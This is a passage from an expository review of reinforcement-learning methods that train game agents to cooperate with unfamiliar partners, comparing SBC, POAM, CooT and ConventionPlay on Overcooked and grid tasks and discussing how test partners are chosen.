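SBC needed relatively little computing time. It took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes per layout, compared with 1 hour 33 minutes for IPPO, 1 hour 40 minutes for E3T and 3 hours 12 minutes for FCP. MEP took 2 hours 42 minutes, far less than the 15 hours that Yan and colleagues reported, perhaps because its population had only four members.

The clearest result comes from a simpler task, in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals. They can divide the goals in 24 ways. IPPO agents scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, FCP agents scored 987 and 236, and SBC agents scored 982 and 957. The agents had no memory, so the SBC agents can't have built up an estimate of their partners. They must have learned to react to where the others were and take a goal that was still free. Agents can therefore get near-perfect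 scores with partners from other runs of the same method without estimating those partners online, at least when they can see what their partners are doing.

In Overcooked, SBC agents had a recurrent layer and a network that predicted the partner's next action. The prediction network received only the current state, so it made the same prediction for every partner in a given state. Any information specific to the partner would have to be in the recurrent memory, which the researchers did not examine.

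### Learning about a partner during play

Some methods train an agent more directly to tell partners apart. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, who ran the mixed-team StarCraft tests described earlier, also proposed an agent for such teams, called POAM (policy optimisation with agent modelling). An encoder network compresses the agent's own past observations and actions into a short list of numbers. A second network is trained to reconstruct the teammates' observations and actions from this list, so the encoder learns to keep information about the teammates. The policy receives the list as an extra input and learns by a policy-gradient method like PPO. The agent needs access to its teammates' observations only during training.

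POAM agents trained in teams with partners trained with IPPO, MAPPO and three forms of Q-learning. They generally scored higher than agents trained in the same mixed teams without POAM's encoder, and they coped with unseen teammates from new runs of the same algorithms.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to learn about a partner over several episodes. To create varied partners, they gave each one a hidden preference, such as a bonus for picking up onions or a penalty for picking up plates. They used MAPPO to train each partner together with a best-response agent, which learned how best to play with that partner. The transformer then learned to imitate the best-response agents. In each training example, it received five episodes with one partner and a separate game state, and it had to predict the action that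 partner's best-response agent would take in that state.

At test time, CooT starts with no information about its partner. After each episode, it adds a recording of that episode to its input and drops the oldest one, while its weights stay fixed. The table compares CooT with two methods that used similar training partners. Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) trains one recurrent policy with the whole population by reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning imitates the best responses, as CooT does, but receives only the current state as input. The scores are averages over 50 episodes with each of 10 to 15 held-out partners.

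| Layout | HSP | Behaviour cloning | CooT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 | 26.2 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 29.4 | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 | 10.8 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 108.8 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 55.0 | 99.0 | 101.9 |
| **Average** | 56.2 | 50.8 | 68.8 |

About three quarters of CooT's 12.6-point average lead over HSP comes from Bothway Coordination. Behaviour cloning did almost as well as CooT there without any record of the partner, so that part of the lead probably has little to do with adaptation. The layout with several recipes provides better evidence. CooT scored 46.0 there, while a recurrent version of behaviour cloning, whose memory covered the current episode but not earlier ones, scored 22.0.

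CooT's scores also rose over roughly the first 15 episodes with a new partner, while the other methods' scores stayed mostly flat. The researchers tried to adapt HSP agents by continuing to train them with MAPPO during the test. On Coordination Ring, these agents' average score was close to 30 at low learning rates and fell to 22 at the highest rate reported. Fifty episodes are evidently too few for MAPPO to adjust an agent's weights to a new partner. The main comparison did not include an ordinary MAPPO self-play agent.

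When the researchers replaced CooT's partner with one that had a different preference, CooT took between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. Its input holds five episodes, so recordings of the old partner are gone after five. In the three cases where CooT took five or six episodes, it may have recovered only because those recordings were gone. In the other three it took one or two, so it could sometimes adjust while most of its input still described the old partner.

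Another 36 people played eight rounds with each of four agents on Coordination Ring. Teams with CooT averaged 63.5, compared with 53.0 for teams with MEP, the next best agent. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner, but the participants' ratings of how well each agent adapted were much closer, at 3.1 for CooT and 2.9 for MEP. People noticed some adaptation, but it may not have been the main reason they preferred CooT.

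All these methods train the agent to follow its partner. ConventionPlay, which Sriraman and colleagues introduced in October 2026, prepares it for partners who can also change. Suppose two agents play 20 rounds. The partner's current convention is worth 0.4 points a round, and a better one is worth 1. If the agent follows the partner, the pair scores 8. If it insists on the better convention for the first four rounds, the pair scores nothing in those rounds, then 16 if the partner can switch, or 6.4 if the partner can't and the agent goes back to following. Insisting is worthwhile if the chance that the partner can switch is greater than one in six, but an agent trained only with inflexible partners never has a reason to try it.

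ConventionPlay trains agents at three levels. At the lowest level, self-play agents each follow one convention. ConventionPlay tests these agents with one another and groups those with similar patterns of scores. At the next level, each agent trains with partners from only some of the groups, so it can follow only a limited set of conventions. The final agent trains with agents from both lower levels. It uses PPO and a recurrent network, and during training its critic also learns to identify the partner.

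The table compares ConventionPlay with FCP in versions of the tasks where each convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the range possible in each task. Even a perfect agent would score below 100, because some partners can't follow the best convention.

| Task | Fixed partners: FCP | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Flexible partners: FCP | Flexible partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
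| Repeated matching game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object with tools | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's lead was largest with flexible partners. In the building task, FCP and a flexible partner could each keep waiting for the other to commit to a plan. FCP's score on this task varied widely across five runs, with a standard deviation of 23.6, so some runs must have avoided the problem.

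The recorded moves provide direct evidence of adaptation. When a partner was fixed on the least valuable convention in the matching game, most methods adopted that convention within one to three steps, while ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six. This slightly reduced its performance with inflexible partners. ConventionPlay's advantage grew when the researchers gave flexible partners more steps before they had to commit.

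### Where the test partners come from

A held-out partner, one the agent never met in training, may still come from the same source as the training partners. CooT's training and test partners all came from methods that produce varied MAPPO agents, and most had hidden preferences built from the same short list of events. Testing more of these partners would give a more precise estimate of how CooT does with partners of this kind, but it would not show how CooT does with a cook whose habits no combination of these preferences would produce.

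Wang and colleagues tested whether the two groups of partners were different. When they paired partners from one group with best responses from the other, the scores were low, so CooT couldn't have succeeded just by memorising one training partner's best response. They also found that the training partners' action probabilities differed more from the test partners' than a random policy's did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two cooks who both avoid plates but walk different routes will choose different actions in many situations, while a random policy always gives some probability to whatever the other cook does.

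Cross-play has a similar limitation. When two SBC agents play together, both have practised working around partners' detours, so the score reflects the flexibility of both. Kang and colleagues therefore also paired SBC agents with partners trained by IPPO, FCP, MEP, E3T and GAMMA, and SBC had the highest average of the methods they compared. This is a better test, although all the partners still learned with the same base algorithm.

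Sriraman and colleagues also wrote some test partners by hand. In the matching game, for example, one kind of partner repeats its favourite action until it sees the agent play one particular alternative, and then copies the agent. ConventionPlay also did better than the other methods with these partners, which switched between familiar conventions in a new way. The game has eight actions to match on, and the researchers had set the training program to look for eight conventions, but nobody could supply that number in advance for a real kitchen.

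The designers of Melting Pot supply its test co-players, so a method such as RPM can't produce its own test partners. Testing with people is even more independent, and it can change the ranking. In the Overcooked comparison, FCP had a higher cross-play score than E3T on all five layouts. Kang and colleagues then asked 40 people to play one-minute games with the agents. Averaged over the layouts, teams delivered 2.9 soups per game with SBC, 2.6 with E3T, 1.4 with FCP and 1.2 with IPPO. GAMMA also averaged 1.4, although it had clearly beaten FCP in its own study with people.
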